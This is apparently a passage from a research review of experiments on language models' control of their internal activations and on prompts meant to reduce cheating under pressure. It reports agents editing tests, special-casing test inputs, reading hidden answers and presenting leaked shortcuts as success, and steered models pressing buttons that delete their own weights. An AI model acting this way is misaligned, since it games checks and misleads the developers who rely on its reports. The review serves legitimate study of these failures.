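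The models could report and control some directions much better than others. They did best with a direction that separated acceptable from unacceptable behaviour, which has an obvious meaning. Among directions without an obvious meaning, they did better with those along which their activations varied most. Control was also imprecise. When Ji-An and colleagues targeted one of the 32 directions with the most variation, it moved more than other directions did on average, but the 128th did not. They estimate that the models can control a space of 32 to 128 dimensions.

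This does not contradict Fonseca Rivera and Africa's analysis, in which a push is easiest to detect along a direction with little normal variation. Their analysis concerns injected pushes of a fixed size, whereas Ji-An and colleagues used natural differences between sentences, which are largest where the activations vary a lot. Desperation has an obvious meaning and probably varies a good deal in a struggling agent, so it is a reasonable candidate for control, although Ji-An and colleagues did not test it.

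The models had much less control when the researchers supplied the sentence, which suggests that most of the effect comes from what the models choose to write about. If the examples labelled 1 all describe kind acts, a model can get a high score by writing about another kind act, without any access to its activations. Singh and colleagues had raised the same problem for the reporting task.

Supplying the sentence does not entirely remove the problem. A model that has just read many examples may plan to write something kind, and traces of that plan could remain in its activations while it processes the researchers' sentence.

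### A fixed sentence and a hidden rule

Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) designed a stricter test in *In-Context Neurofeedback*. They wanted a model to control something to which it had privileged access, meaning that its internal states contain the information but an observer who sees only the text cannot work it out. A person has this kind of access to their own hunger, which others have to infer from the person's appearance and words.

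In their test, a model plays a game where the goal is to score as high as possible, but it may reply only with one particular sentence. After each reply, a probe reads the model's activations, and the user reports the resulting score from 0 to 100. The probe measures how positive, morally acceptable or true the sentence seems to be, but the model isn't told this. It repeats the sentence for 50 rounds and has to find out by trial and error what raises the score.

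A model that writes the same words in every round can still have different activations in round 50 than in round 1, because the activations for a sentence depend on the whole conversation before it. In experiments with the same structure, people learn to change their brain activity while looking at one unchanging picture.

Aoki and colleagues compared sessions in which a higher probe reading earned a better score, sessions in which a lower reading did, and sessions with random scores. A model with good control should raise the reading in the first case and lower it in the second. On the sentiment task, at the middle layer, the reading rose in all three cases, even when the scores were random. Most of the rise therefore came from something the sessions had in common, perhaps just the growing length of the conversation.

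The final readings still showed a significant difference in the right direction in 45 of 120 comparisons across four models, three tasks and five layers. Half of the 120 comparisons used the probe, and half used the model's own judgement of the sentence. The differences were all small, less than half a standard deviation, and appeared mostly in the sentiment task and in one model, Qwen3-8B.

Aoki and colleagues conclude that the models did not show reliable control. That seems right, but 45 significant results are too many to be due to chance, so something must have differed between the sessions. The models may have had a little control. The sessions may also have displayed different numbers, and a run of high scores might act like praise and make a sentiment reading more positive by itself. Aoki and colleagues also point out that failing the test doesn't prove that a model lacks the ability.

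### Separating the writer from the subject

Aoki and colleagues had shown that models could succeed at the original task by matching patterns in the text, but not that they actually did so. In *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026) tested whether they did by splitting the task between two models. A writer model chose the sentences, and a subject model read them. The subject's activations determined the score that the writer saw.

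They used 42 scores and designed most of them to be hard to guess from the text. One, for example, measured how sharply the activations change direction from one token to the next. They scaled each score so that nearly all ordinary sentences fell within a range of 100 points, then told the writer to raise or lower the score over 20 turns.

When writing for themselves, Google's Gemma 4 31B moved its score by 24 points and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B by 11, while three other models barely moved theirs. But Gemma and Qwen moved other models' scores by similar amounts, and none of the five models had a significant advantage with its own activations. A model that writes well can evidently learn which sentences score well, even when the score is obscure and belongs to another model.

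This leaves open whether the subject does anything as it reads. Baldelli and colleagues give three possible explanations for why a score might change as instructed. The table shows which explanations are possible under each arrangement.

| Explanation | Model writes for itself | Another model writes | Sentence is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The writer learns from the scores which sentences do well | Possible | Possible | Ruled out |
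| The model consults its own activations to choose sentences | Possible | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| The model changes how it processes a sentence | Possible | Possible | Possible |

When the sentence is fixed, the model can't change the score by choosing different words. If the score still changes with the instruction, the model must be processing the same words differently.

Baldelli and colleagues ran this version on ten models, with 40 sentences and 30 turns per session. Scores also drift for unrelated reasons, so they measured control with a double subtraction:

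control = (real − random, when told to raise the score) − (real − random, when told to lower it)

"Real" is the score in a session where the model sees its true scores, and "random" is the score in a matching session where it sees random numbers. The subtraction inside each bracket removes drift that occurs with any feedback. Subtracting the second bracket from the first removes any effect that true scores have regardless of the instruction, such as a general response to seeing high numbers.

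Ten models tried to raise a score and to lower it, and for seven of them the gap between the two results was within 0.2 points of zero. The other three showed small but statistically significant control, with gaps of 0.4 points for Gemma 4 31B, 1.1 for Qwen3.6-27B and 1.8 for Qwen3.5-27B. The average movement in each direction was half the gap. In the two Qwen models, the effect appeared within the first few turns and was just as large when the model had no information about what the score measured.

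The evidence is fairly clear that learning which text scores well explains much of the original effect, but that a few models can also very slightly change how they process a fixed sentence. Baldelli and colleagues note a remaining weakness: random scores might affect a model differently depending on whether it is trying to raise or lower the score.

### Thinking about one thing while writing another

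Models have much more control when the prompt names the state they should change. In another experiment from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey asked Claude models to copy out a sentence while thinking about something unrelated, such as aquariums, and in other trials told them not to think about it. Lindsey measured how closely the model's activations lined up with the direction for aquariums as it wrote.

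In every model, the concept was stronger when the prompt included an instruction to think about it. Promising a reward or threatening a punishment for thinking about aquariums had much the same effect as a direct instruction. Including the word in a positive or negative statement, such as "I often think about aquariums", made much less difference. The models were therefore responding to the instruction and not just to the presence of the word.

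The concept faded by the final layer, where the model settles on its next word, in Opus 4.1 but not in the older Claude 3 models. Opus 4.1 could apparently keep a concept active without becoming more likely to write about it. A coding agent would need a similar ability if it were to stay calm without adding remarks about calmness to its code.

Lindsey says that models may not need introspection to change their internal states on request. *Internal state control is a general property of LLMs* (2026), a replication in 14 open models, gives this view some support. The effect appeared in all of them, even one with only 270 million parameters, and did not clearly grow with model size. The paper suggests a simple mechanism that Lindsey had also proposed, in which the instruction marks part of the text as important and the network then pays more attention to it.

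If so, the models are following an instruction rather than monitoring themselves. The ability could still be useful for regulation. A person who counts to ten when angry doesn't need to know how counting works, but does need to notice the anger and decide to start counting. In all of these experiments, the researcher did the noticing and deciding.

Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026) made the most thorough measurements, in *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*. They tested 25 open models on the copying task and added a comparison with prompts that did not mention the concept. They also asked the models to think about the concept at an intensity from 1 to 4. In most models, the measured strength usually rose in the requested order. These models could also concentrate the concept in a requested part of the sentence, most reliably the end, but no model could confine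 it to a particular layer.

More capable models did not show greater control. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, had the highest overall score, and several of the newest models scored near the bottom. But Kowalski and colleagues also compared training stages in two models and found that control increased during training in both, although neither had been trained for it.

An agent would have to exercise this control while doing difficult work. Kowalski and colleagues tested this by having Gemma 3 27B factor polynomials while thinking about an unrelated concept. Thinking about the concept did not make its answers less accurate. The concept's internal representation weakened slightly as the problems got harder, and on the hardest ones, where Gemma got only about 11% right, the researchers could no longer be confident that it was elevated at all. This is discouraging because an agent most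 needs to calm down when it is working on a problem it can't solve.

### What "do not think about it" achieves

Raising a concept and lowering one produced very different results. The table shows results from Kowalski and colleagues for five models. The second and third columns are in standard deviations of the level measured without instruction. In the third column, a positive number means the concept fell below that level. The last column gives the correlation between the requested and measured order of intensity, where 1 is perfect.

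| Model | Rise when told to think about it | Fall when told not to | Intensity control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.96 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 6.08 | 0.17 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 3.27 | 0.23 | 0.85 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.38 | 1.45 | 0.70 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.38 |

Telling a model not to think about bread generally brought bread back to the level it would have had without any mention. Only Gemma 4 31B went clearly below that level, and it was also one of the weakest at raising a concept. The small positive numbers in the third column mean little, because each comes from the layer with the best result.

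Even when the measured strength of a forbidden concept falls back to its level when unmentioned, this may overstate how well the model has suppressed it. In Gemma 3 27B, the activations still pointed slightly towards the forbidden concept in later layers, but the measured strength fell because the activations shrank overall. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, used a different measure and found that a trace of the concept remained. Their method lists the words that a model's activations make it more likely to say, immediately or later. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" was first on the list in several layers. When they asked it to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence, "nine" appeared first, followed by "seven" in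 later layers.

A concept appeared much less often when Claude was told to ignore it than when Claude was told to concentrate on it, but more often than when the concept wasn't mentioned. People show a similar pattern, known as the white bear effect, in which trying not to think of a white bear brings one to mind. Telling Claude "don't think about" a concept worked less well than calling the concept irrelevant, and sometimes just mentioning a concept activated it almost as strongly as an instruction to focus on it. The replication in open models found no advantage in calling the concept irrelevant, but it measured the concept by Lindsey's method.

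Gurnee and colleagues also report that when Claude failed to suppress a forbidden thought, the word "damn" appeared in its activations. They interpret this as a sign that the model monitors its own behaviour. If they are right, this is an example of monitoring without control, since Claude detected the failure but did not suppress the thought.

These results are less encouraging for desperation than they look. In the bread experiments, the representation of bread is active only because the instruction not to think about bread mentions it, so returning to the level it would have without that mention removes nearly all of the activation. A failing agent's desperation comes from eight error messages, so it would be present even if no instruction mentioned it. An instruction that worked only as well as "do not think about bread" would therefore leave the agent just as desperate as before, and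 one that mentioned desperation might even increase it.

### When two answers compete

A model might also regulate its internal states without directly lowering one, by detecting a conflict between two states and handling it differently from a case where one clearly dominates. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) looked for this by asking factual questions alongside a false claim, such as that the capital of France is New York.

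The researchers measured how strongly each answer was present while the model reasoned. They copied the model's activations into a separate prompt that led it to describe what they represented, then checked whether the description mentioned Paris or New York. An answer's dominance is roughly the share of tokens and layers where it appeared. When the researchers strengthened the answer a model was not going to choose, the model's preference moved towards that answer in 67% to 85% of cases, so these states influence what the model says.

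They then borrowed the reporting task from neurofeedback. After 30 labelled examples, models had to predict whether an answer's dominance was low, medium or high. They were right 42% to 54% of the time, against 33% for guessing. Where two models' internal states differed, each predicted its own better than the other's. When the researchers injected the false answer into Gemma 3 27B without changing the text, it reported high dominance for that answer in 47% of cases, up from 17%. Injecting an unrelated answer made little difference. Unlike the reports in the original neurofeedback work, these must depend partly on the internal state.

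For the main test, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues defined a conflict score that is high only when both answers are strong and about equally so:

conflict = *p* × *q* × (1 − |*p* − *q*|)

Here *p* and *q* are the strengths of the two answers at a given token. The conflict is 0.64 if both are 0.8, but only about 0.06 if one is 0.8 and the other is 0.2.

The prompts told Llama 3.3 70B what to do if its own knowledge conflicted with the user's claim. The table shows how often the model gave the false answer.

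| Instruction | Low conflict | High conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the user | 39% | 53% |
| Trust your own knowledge | 11% | 7% |

Llama followed both instructions more closely when the internal conflict was greater. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues suggest that the model may track this conflict and use it to regulate its behaviour, much as a coding agent would have to do with pressure. They call the evidence supportive and say that confirming a separate monitoring mechanism would require tracing how the model does this.

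A simpler explanation is that any instruction can change which answer the model gives when two answers are almost equally strong, but the same instruction may not be enough when one is much stronger. This would produce the pattern in the table without the model detecting any conflict. Under either explanation, when an agent's tests contradict its specification, a rule about which to trust should have the most influence if the tests and the specification otherwise affect the agent about equally.

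The instructions also changed the internal states. In Gemma, the true and false answers were about equally dominant when it was instructed to trust its own knowledge, but the false answer was much more dominant when it was instructed to trust the user. This is a much bigger change than any model achieved with a fixed sentence and a hidden rule. However, these instructions were about how to treat the information Gemma had, not about adjusting its activations, and Gemma could reason in writing before it answered.

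### Calming down by paying attention

One of Baldelli and colleagues' later experiments comes closest to testing self-calming directly. They trained six probes, one of which detected negative emotions such as sadness, anger and fear. They then had eight models repeat sentences that a probe had flagged, and asked them to raise or lower the probe's score. In some sessions, they told the model what the probe detected and suggested a mental strategy, which for negative emotion was to attend to a calm and settled mood.

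On average across the six probes, no model lowered the score when asked. Only Qwen3.5-27B showed any control, about one point, and that came from raising the score. In three other models, asking for a lower score slightly raised it, mostly when the model knew what the probe measured. Scores drifted by tens of points over a session whether the feedback was real or random. Letting the models reason before each sentence made the results noisier but produced no lasting control. These results show no sign that a model can calm itself by attention alone, though an average over six probes could hide a small success with emotion, and the sentences were not about the model's own situation.

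Qwen3.6-27B is the most relevant model because Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues found pressure rising in it before an agent tampered with its tests. It had some control over a fixed sentence, but the score differed by only 1.1 points between its attempts to raise it and its attempts to lower it. Telling the model not to think about a concept barely lowered the concept's level below where it was when the concept wasn't mentioned, and the model did not reliably lower the scores of the six probes.

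The model that Kowalski and colleagues tested did respond when told to think about something. An agent might therefore do better to concentrate on calm than to try not to be desperate. Steering Claude towards calm reduced its cheating, so stronger activation along the calm direction could help. But the concepts tested were simple ones like bread. Thinking about calm may activate what the model knows about the word without having the same effect as steering, and the desperation could remain.

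Models can probably change their internal states more by writing than by silently directing their attention. The largest changes in these experiments came when models chose their own words, and what an agent writes stays in its context, where it can influence every later step. An agent that wrote "the two tests contradict each other, so this failure is evidence about the tests" would have something to attend to besides the error messages. This would be a form of reappraisal, and it needs no special access to activations.

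It would also make the effect harder to measure. A desperation probe's reading may fall while the agent writes a calm sentence only because the sentence is calm, just as a sentence about kindness scores well on a morality probe. It is better to take the reading when the next error message arrives, since the agent did not write that text. If the reading is lower there than it would have been without the calm sentence, and the agent does not edit the test file, the sentence has affected more than the tone of the text.

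## What models do when pushed off course or given tools to steer themselves

Two kinds of experiment let the model decide whether something should change, unlike those in which researchers ask it to think about aquariums or raise a score. In one, researchers push a model off topic and see whether it returns to the question. In the other, they give it tools to steer its own activations and see whether it uses them.

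### Returning to the question

In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.3 70B how to calculate a probability while steering it towards a feature for human body positions. The model began by discussing standing, sitting and lying. Then it wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly relevant explanation of probability, apart from a stray reference to a law of optics. It recovered even though the steering stayed on throughout.

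The researchers repeated this more than 4,500 times on each of five models, using 38 everyday questions such as how to organise a closet. They chose features unrelated to the question and set each feature's strength so that first attempts would score about 30 out of 100. Weaker steering did little, and stronger steering produced gibberish. Another model split each response wherever the steered model explicitly started over, then scored each attempt. A restart counted as a recovery only if the last attempt scored higher than the first.

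When steered, Llama 3.3 70B started over in 7.4% of runs and recovered in 3.8%. Its recovery rate was about the same, 3.6%, when the steering used directions built from the titles of Wikipedia articles. Llama 3.1 8B and three Gemma 2 models started over in at most 1.2% of runs and recovered in under 1%. With the steering off, none of 7,892 runs included a restart, so the steering caused the restarts.

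The researchers tested only one large model, so the gap could come from its size, design or training. The 3.8% may also be favourable, since they chose which layer to steer partly because recoveries there were easier to interpret.

### Whether the model noticed its state or read its text

A model that answers a probability question with three sentences about lying down can detect the mistake from the text alone. To test whether the text was enough to prompt a restart, McKenzie and colleagues gave unsteered Llama the openings of steered answers that had gone off topic, as if it had written them itself. It started over in 7% to 13.5% of cases, depending on the length of the opening, and about 95% of those restarts improved the answer. With steering on, the model started over in only 2% to 3% of runs on the same questions, and about half of those restarts helped.

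A restart therefore doesn't require the model to notice its internal state. Steering even seems to have made restarts less likely, though part of that difference arises because the researchers needed long off-topic openings and so excluded questions on which the steered model had recovered early. If desperation has a similar effect, an agent under pressure will be worse at spotting its own mistakes than a calm model reading the same transcript.

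The model's behavior after the restart is harder to explain. Each corrected sentence gives the model more relevant text to continue from, which might be enough to keep it on topic. The researchers tested this by giving the steered model a relevant opening of the same length as a natural correction and letting it continue. The continuations scored 30.4 for relevance, compared with 8.7 without the opening and 54.5 for the model's own corrections.

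McKenzie and colleagues conclude that relevant text explains about half of the improvement. The rest might come from internal resistance to the steering, or from the corrections being more helpful to read than a generic opening. The comparison may also favour the natural corrections, because they came from runs where the model had already recovered, whereas the new continuations could succeed or fail. The evidence for internal resistance is therefore at most suggestive.

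The researchers also looked for features involved in recovery. They found 26 that responded differently depending on whether an answer matched its question, then switched them off during steering. The table compares this with switching off 26 random features with similar activity, and with instructing the model to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic.

| Condition, Llama 3.3 70B with steering | Started over | Started over and improved |
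|---|---|---|
| No change | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| 26 selected features off | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| 26 random features off | 7.9% | 4.2% |
| Instruction to get back on track | 31.7% | 14.8% |

The selected features contribute to restarts, but most restarts still happen without them. About half of the 26 features were no more active on off-topic text than on relevant text, so they do not simply detect when the model has gone off topic.

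About half of the restarts helped in every row. The instruction made the model try to correct itself four times as often without making each attempt more likely to succeed. Total recoveries rose almost as much, which is useful, but this doesn't show that the model became better at resisting the steering.

Fine-tuning had a similar effect. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on examples in which an answer drifts onto another subject, such as Roman aqueducts, followed by an admission of the mistake and a corrected answer. They trained it only on the admission and correction so that it wouldn't learn to drift. The more of these examples the training included, the more often the steered model started over, but the share of restarts that helped did not rise. McKenzie and colleagues did not steer the model during training, but they suggest that doing so might teach it real resistance.

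### What counting restarts leaves out

The count includes only recoveries that the model announces. A smaller model might return to the question without comment, and the comparison between models would miss it. McKenzie and colleagues tried to count silent recoveries by having a judge model rate any return to the topic from 0 to 10. A person who rated 40 of the same responses gave an average of 3.3 to those the judge had rated 8 or higher. Some of those had never gone off topic. The researchers therefore did not base any numbers on the judge's ratings.

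This matters for the coding agent because its best response to pressure might be silent. If it is about to edit the test file and goes back to the specification instead, it has changed course even if it never writes "wait". It could also announce that it is starting over and then edit the test file anyway.

The experiment also made drift unusually easy to spot. The researchers excluded abstract features, because models have trouble recognising that kind of steering as abnormal, and any feature that the question itself would activate. Desperation is abstract, and failing tests activate it naturally. It leads the agent to take a shortcut that looks like progress on the task, so the agent's text might contain nothing as conspicuous as a paragraph about lying down.

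### Giving models the controls

In April 2026, Sauers, Imago, Janus and Tessera gave Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, a tool that immediately steered one of the model's own features. Black and Bloom credit this as a precedent for their own work. Kimi could experiment as much as it liked, then had to compare how it felt with and without steering, ignoring any emotional subject matter, and give a score from 0 to 100. The researchers encouraged Kimi to use the tool, so the experiment bears on whether a model can notice steering, not on whether it would choose to change its state. Anything Kimi wrote after using the tool was also steered, so it could have based its score on that text.

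Black and Bloom made their 40 directions available to Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B through tools. One tool applied a direction at a dose the model chose, and another cleared all effects. In the free-play version, where the models could use the tools in any way, both most often chose the directions labelled "creative", "focused" and "curious", each about twice as often as any of the other 37.

Early on, the models often took doses so large that they got stuck in repetitive loops and could no longer write the command to clear the effects. The researchers added a monitor that cleared the effects the first time a model's writing broke down and ended the run the second time.

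The placebo arm was identical except that the tools did nothing, and the models still acted out the effects as a person might.

The models' choices are more informative than their descriptions, because any consistent difference between the two arms must come from the steering. Qwen3-8B chose negative states such as "melancholic" about three times as often when the steering was real, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Qwen3-32B's choices showed no significant difference. Black and Bloom don't know whether the smaller model preferred these states or was testing how they combined with others. It's also possible that steering a model towards melancholy makes it more likely to produce gloomy words, and so to pick tools with gloomy names.

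One pattern in the free-play runs looks like regulation. After taking "anhedonic", which means unable to feel pleasure, the models took "blissful" next 3.8 times as often as expected from its overall popularity. But this happened only ten times, and the models might have paired the two just because of their names. The models also tended to take "desperate" after a fictional drug called luciperidone, which is hard to interpret as an attempt to feel better.

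### Using the tools at work

Black and Bloom next had the models solve school maths problems with a shorter list of tools. The list was mostly directions that sounded useful for work, plus two odd ones, "dumbed_down" and "ego_death". In about 1,000 runs where using the tools was optional, neither model used them.

When the instructions required them to use the tools, both models did so almost every time, usually choosing "focused" or "creative". Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell by up to 42 percentage points, while Qwen3-32B's stayed at about 82% to 84%. So not using the tools was the right choice for the smaller model and didn't hurt the larger one's accuracy. Like a person calmly solving easy problems, the models had no reason to regulate themselves, so these runs don't show what a model would do when it needed to.

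Black and Bloom used a simulated user who rejected every answer, even correct ones, for five rounds. Some of the problems were impossible. Qwen3-8B used the self-steering tools in up to 68% of runs, depending on the user's tone, while Qwen3-32B used them in fewer than 10% whatever the tone.

Pressure alone doesn't easily explain the effect of tone. Qwen3-8B's highest rate of tool use came with a sarcastic user. With an aggressive user the rate was only about 10%, much the same as with a neutral one. *The Pain Axis* (Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, 2026) measured a direction for pain in 25 open models, including Qwen3-8B, as they read different kinds of conversation. Repeated rejection raised the average reading to 0.72 standard deviations above the mean for all the conversations, and anger and insults raised it to 0.64. If such a state were causing the models to use the tools, an aggressive user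 should have had more effect than a neutral one. Perhaps Qwen3-8B took sarcasm as a hint that it wasn't thinking clearly and should use the tools.

The tools it chose are also hard to interpret. It mostly used the work-related ones, but "dumbed_down" was its second most common choice, and it chose "ego_death" surprisingly often. In free play, it had never chosen "dumbed_down". Black and Bloom suggest the model might have used it as an off switch under distress. But the model had 40 options in free play and far fewer here, so some increase is expected. The models rarely gave a reason before choosing.

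If "dumbed_down" did work as an off switch, it would be a bad way to regulate. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues stopped a Qwen model from cheating by subtracting so much task badness that it no longer registered failure, and a model that made itself less able to think could have much the same problem. In a better example, Qwen3-8B faced an impossible problem and a doubtful user, chose "honest", and then stated a little more firmly that the problem had no solution. A coding agent with contradictory tests should likewise say that its task has no solution, although it shouldn't need a tool to do so.

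In the frustration runs, the smaller model sometimes changed its own state after the user rejected its answer, without being told to. This makes these runs the closest of Black and Bloom's experiments to regulation, though the user's messages alone could have prompted that choice. The runs can't show whether steering helped the models do better, because the user rejected every answer.

### Removing a state that a researcher imposed

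Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, controlled the model's state directly by building a direction that runs from negative states, such as frustration and dread, to positive ones, such as contentment and relief. They told OLMo 2 32B that they would apply an "adjustment" to its internals, without saying what it did, and steered the model as it wrote a short text. They then gave it one tool to apply the adjustment and another to clear it. Over eight rounds, they asked the model how things were going and recorded which tools it used. From the second round on, the steering was active unless the model changed it.

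| Steering | Rounds in which the model cleared it |
|---|---|
| Negative, full strength | about 35% |
| Negative, half strength | about 21% |
| Random direction | about 7% |
| Positive | 4–5% |

The model cleared negative steering more often when the steering was stronger, and much more often than it cleared random steering. It rarely gave itself positive steering. Even after the strongest dose, it did so in 13.5% of conversations, not significantly more than the 10% with no earlier steering. In one round, it wrote, "As an AI, I do not have personal experiences", and cleared the negative steering in the same reply.

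This is better evidence than the frustration runs that a model can act on an internal state. It doesn't show that the model noticed the state other than by reading its own text. Berg and Kaiser acknowledge that steering also changed what the model wrote, so it may have read its own gloomy reports and reset the system. Negative steering might also make the word "reset" more likely, because people reset things that have gone wrong. A tool with the same name that did nothing would help test this. If the model was responding to the state, it should stop using a tool that worked and keep trying one that didn't.

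The same researchers ruled out the effect of text in a different experiment. Without steering, seven open models wrote about visits to two places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". Each model then reprocessed the same text while the researchers steered it only during the passages about one place. They then turned the steering off and asked the model which place it would rather continue in. In five of the seven models, positive steering made the steered place more attractive and negative steering made it less so, even though the text was identical. Traces of an earlier state can therefore influence a later choice without appearing in the text.

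But the models seem to treat those traces as facts about the places described, not as information about themselves. When the passages described visits by a person called Maya, steering changed the model's own choice by about the same amount in all three models tested. It also changed their predictions about Sam, who had never visited either place. Similarly, a coding agent might come to represent its test file as bad without detecting anything about its own condition, which could lead it to abandon the task or delete the test.

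Berg and Kaiser found that this influence on choice was weak in early versions of OLMo and emerged mainly during preference training. Macar and colleagues had found that OLMo first reliably detected injected thoughts at the same stage. The two may share a cause, though preference training changes a model in many ways.

Tagliabue and colleagues ran an experiment based on studies of whether animals in pain give themselves painkillers. Steering fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 models along a pain direction made them much more likely to press harmful buttons, including one that deleted their own weights, even when the button came with no promise of relief. This is a reason to be cautious about any test in which a steered model chooses a tool.

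When the 32B model had to choose between a harmful deletion and a harmless one, it chose the harmful one 94% of the time. A desire to escape the state would not explain that preference, and Tagliabue and colleagues conclude that the pain direction mainly disrupts the models' usual avoidance of harm. If strong pressure has the same effect, an agent given tools to calm itself would have to choose among them when its choices were least reliable.

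## Prompts that ask a model to check itself under pressure

If strong pressure makes an agent's choices less reliable, a developer can make some of those choices in advance and write them into the prompt. This works with any model and needs no access to activations. The table groups these prompts by what they are meant to change and gives an example of each for the coding agent whose tests contradict each other.

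| Kind of prompt | Intended target | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Calming | The agent's state | "Failed tests are a normal part of this work. Take your time." |
| Rule reminder | What the agent treats as allowed | "Follow the specification. Do not edit the tests or write code for particular test inputs." |
| Self-check | How the agent reasons before it acts | "After each failure, say what caused it, look for a flaw in that explanation, and rate your confidence." |
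| Running measure | What the agent knows about its own conduct | "Failed submissions: 8. Same error in a row: 6." |
| Honest exit | Which options the agent has | "If no correct program can pass, write TESTS CONFLICT and stop. That counts as finishing." |

Prompts in real use often combine several of these, which makes it hard to tell which part worked.

### Telling a model to calm down

In *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models*, Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4 reported more anxiety on a questionnaire after reading accounts of traumatic events. Text-based mindfulness exercises then lowered its reported anxiety, but not to the original level.

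The questionnaire recorded only what GPT-4 wrote. A model that has just read a relaxation exercise may give calmer answers because they fit the text, whether or not its internal state has changed. The University of Zurich's announcement of the study also left open whether the results would hold for other models or in longer conversations, and how a model's "emotional stability" affects its work.

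Later research gives reasons for caution. In Jhaveri and colleagues' experiments, Gemma's questionnaire scores did not match the tone of its replies. Baldelli and colleagues found no sign that models could calm themselves by attending to a calm mood.

Emotional wording also has little effect on how well models answer ordinary questions. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) put a sentence expressing an emotion, such as fear or happiness, before questions from six benchmarks, from school maths to social reasoning. Accuracy barely changed in most cases, though it varied more on social questions. On medical questions, "I am extremely afraid" had only slightly more effect than "I am afraid". When a small network trained for the task picked an emotion for each question, accuracy was somewhat higher than the average for fixed emotions, and higher than with no emotional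 sentence. But the sentences expressed the user's feelings, not the model's, and the questions gave the models no reason to cheat.

A small independent experiment in 2026 did measure cheating. The researcher gave DeepSeek V4 Pro 20 easy programming problems with contradictory tests, five times each, and told it to pass the tests "by any means necessary". It cheated in 83 of 100 attempts. The researcher then tried three additions to the prompt:

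| Addition to the prompt | Attempts with cheating |
|---|---|
| None | 83% |
| A pleasant passage as a reward for not cheating | 99% |
| A distressing passage as a punishment for cheating | 97% |
| A note that some tests may be impossible | 67% |

The pleasant passage described sunlight, fresh bread and the company of friends. The distressing one described being trapped in an endless loop of contradictory prompts. In its reasoning, DeepSeek called this "torture", a word not in the prompt, but it still cheated. The researcher suspects that mentioning cheating at all made it seem like an option. The passages were developed for other models, so they also may not have affected DeepSeek's state as intended.

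The researcher had asked Claude to write the last note by identifying and addressing the most distressing part of the task. The researcher concluded that the note worked by relieving desperation. That is possible, but the note contained no soothing language. It said that some tests might be contradictory, told the model not to cheat, and asked for the most correct solution with an explanation in the comments. Any of those could have reduced cheating in a model with no pressure state. The statistical evidence is also weaker than 100 independent attempts would provide, because the attempts covered only 20 problems.

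### Reminding it of the rules

Roth and colleagues found that threats and promises had little effect on cheating in puzzle games, but instructions about rules had a clearer effect. They told five models only to win, to win while following the rules, or to win without any hacking. One version of the hacking ban read "do not exploit bugs, shortcuts, or any unintended behaviors". Cheating fell in all five models as the instructions became stricter, but some cheating continued even under the ban.

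A rule can stop a model from taking one shortcut but not another. In one example of a model's reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro was playing Wordle and found a bug that would reveal the secret word. It decided not to use the bug because that would break the rules, but then started investigating where the game stored the word. Roth and colleagues counted any reading of the hidden answer as a hack, but acknowledge that an agent may sometimes open a file out of curiosity.

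A narrow rule can also fail because it doesn't cover other ways to cheat. The four prompts that Zhong and colleagues compared on their contradictory puzzles all told the models, in capitals, not to modify the tests. A model can obey that ban and still cheat, for example by writing code that treats a test's input as a special case. With the two loosest prompts, GPT-5 and o3 cheated more than 85% of the time.

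The strictest prompt told the models to evaluate the tests critically, to stop and explain if any were flawed, and not to shape their code just to pass. It brought GPT-5's cheating down to 1%, but o3 still cheated 33% of the time. Because the prompt combines a rule with a self-check and an option to stop, the improvement can't be attributed to the rule alone. The choice of prompt did not significantly affect performance on the ordinary version of the puzzles. On the larger software tasks, the strictest prompt helped less, lowering cheating from 66% to 54% for GPT-5 and from 55% to 50% for Claude Opus 4.1.

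A rule may help even less when the shortcut resembles normal work. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) had seven agents build statistical models to predict values in artificial data. An agent could see its score on a public test but not on a second, hidden one. In one task, each row belonged to an entity, such as a user, and the same entities appeared in the training data and the public test. An agent could raise its public score by looking up an entity's earlier values instead of learning a pattern. This was useless on the hidden test, where all the entities were new. Agents could also make progress honestly, unlike on the contradictory puzzles.

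In half the runs, the researchers used a prompt telling the agent that a better score did not count if it depended on "leakage, duplication, entity overlap" or similar shortcuts, and that it should discard such work and report the problem. The warning named the shortcuts the researchers had planted, but the average rate of reward hacking fell only from 60.2% to 54.0%. GPT-5.4 accounted for most of the drop, as its rate fell from 62% to 38%. DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate rose from 51% to 59%, though that could be chance.

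The rule had a larger effect on what the agents wrote about their work. Prasad and colleagues compared matching pairs of runs in which an agent used the shortcut both with and without the rule. With the rule, the share of runs in which the agent openly questioned the method's validity rose from 9.7% to 26.5%, and the share in which it recognised the shortcut but presented it as a success fell from 55.5% to 36.6%. These disclosures are useful to a developer who reads the whole report. But the agents still submitted the same kind of solution, so a developer who judged the prompt by how careful they sounded would overestimate how much it changed their solutions.

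### Asking it to examine its reasoning

Wang and Zhao (2023) introduced a prompt modelled on human metacognition in *Metacognitive Prompting Improves Understanding in Large Language Models*. A single prompt takes the model through five steps, which the coding agent could follow like this:

1. Understand the input. The agent restates what the specification and each test require.
2. Make a preliminary judgment. It decides that its code probably has a bug.
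3. Evaluate that judgment critically. It finds that two tests require different answers for the number 7, which no bug fix can satisfy.
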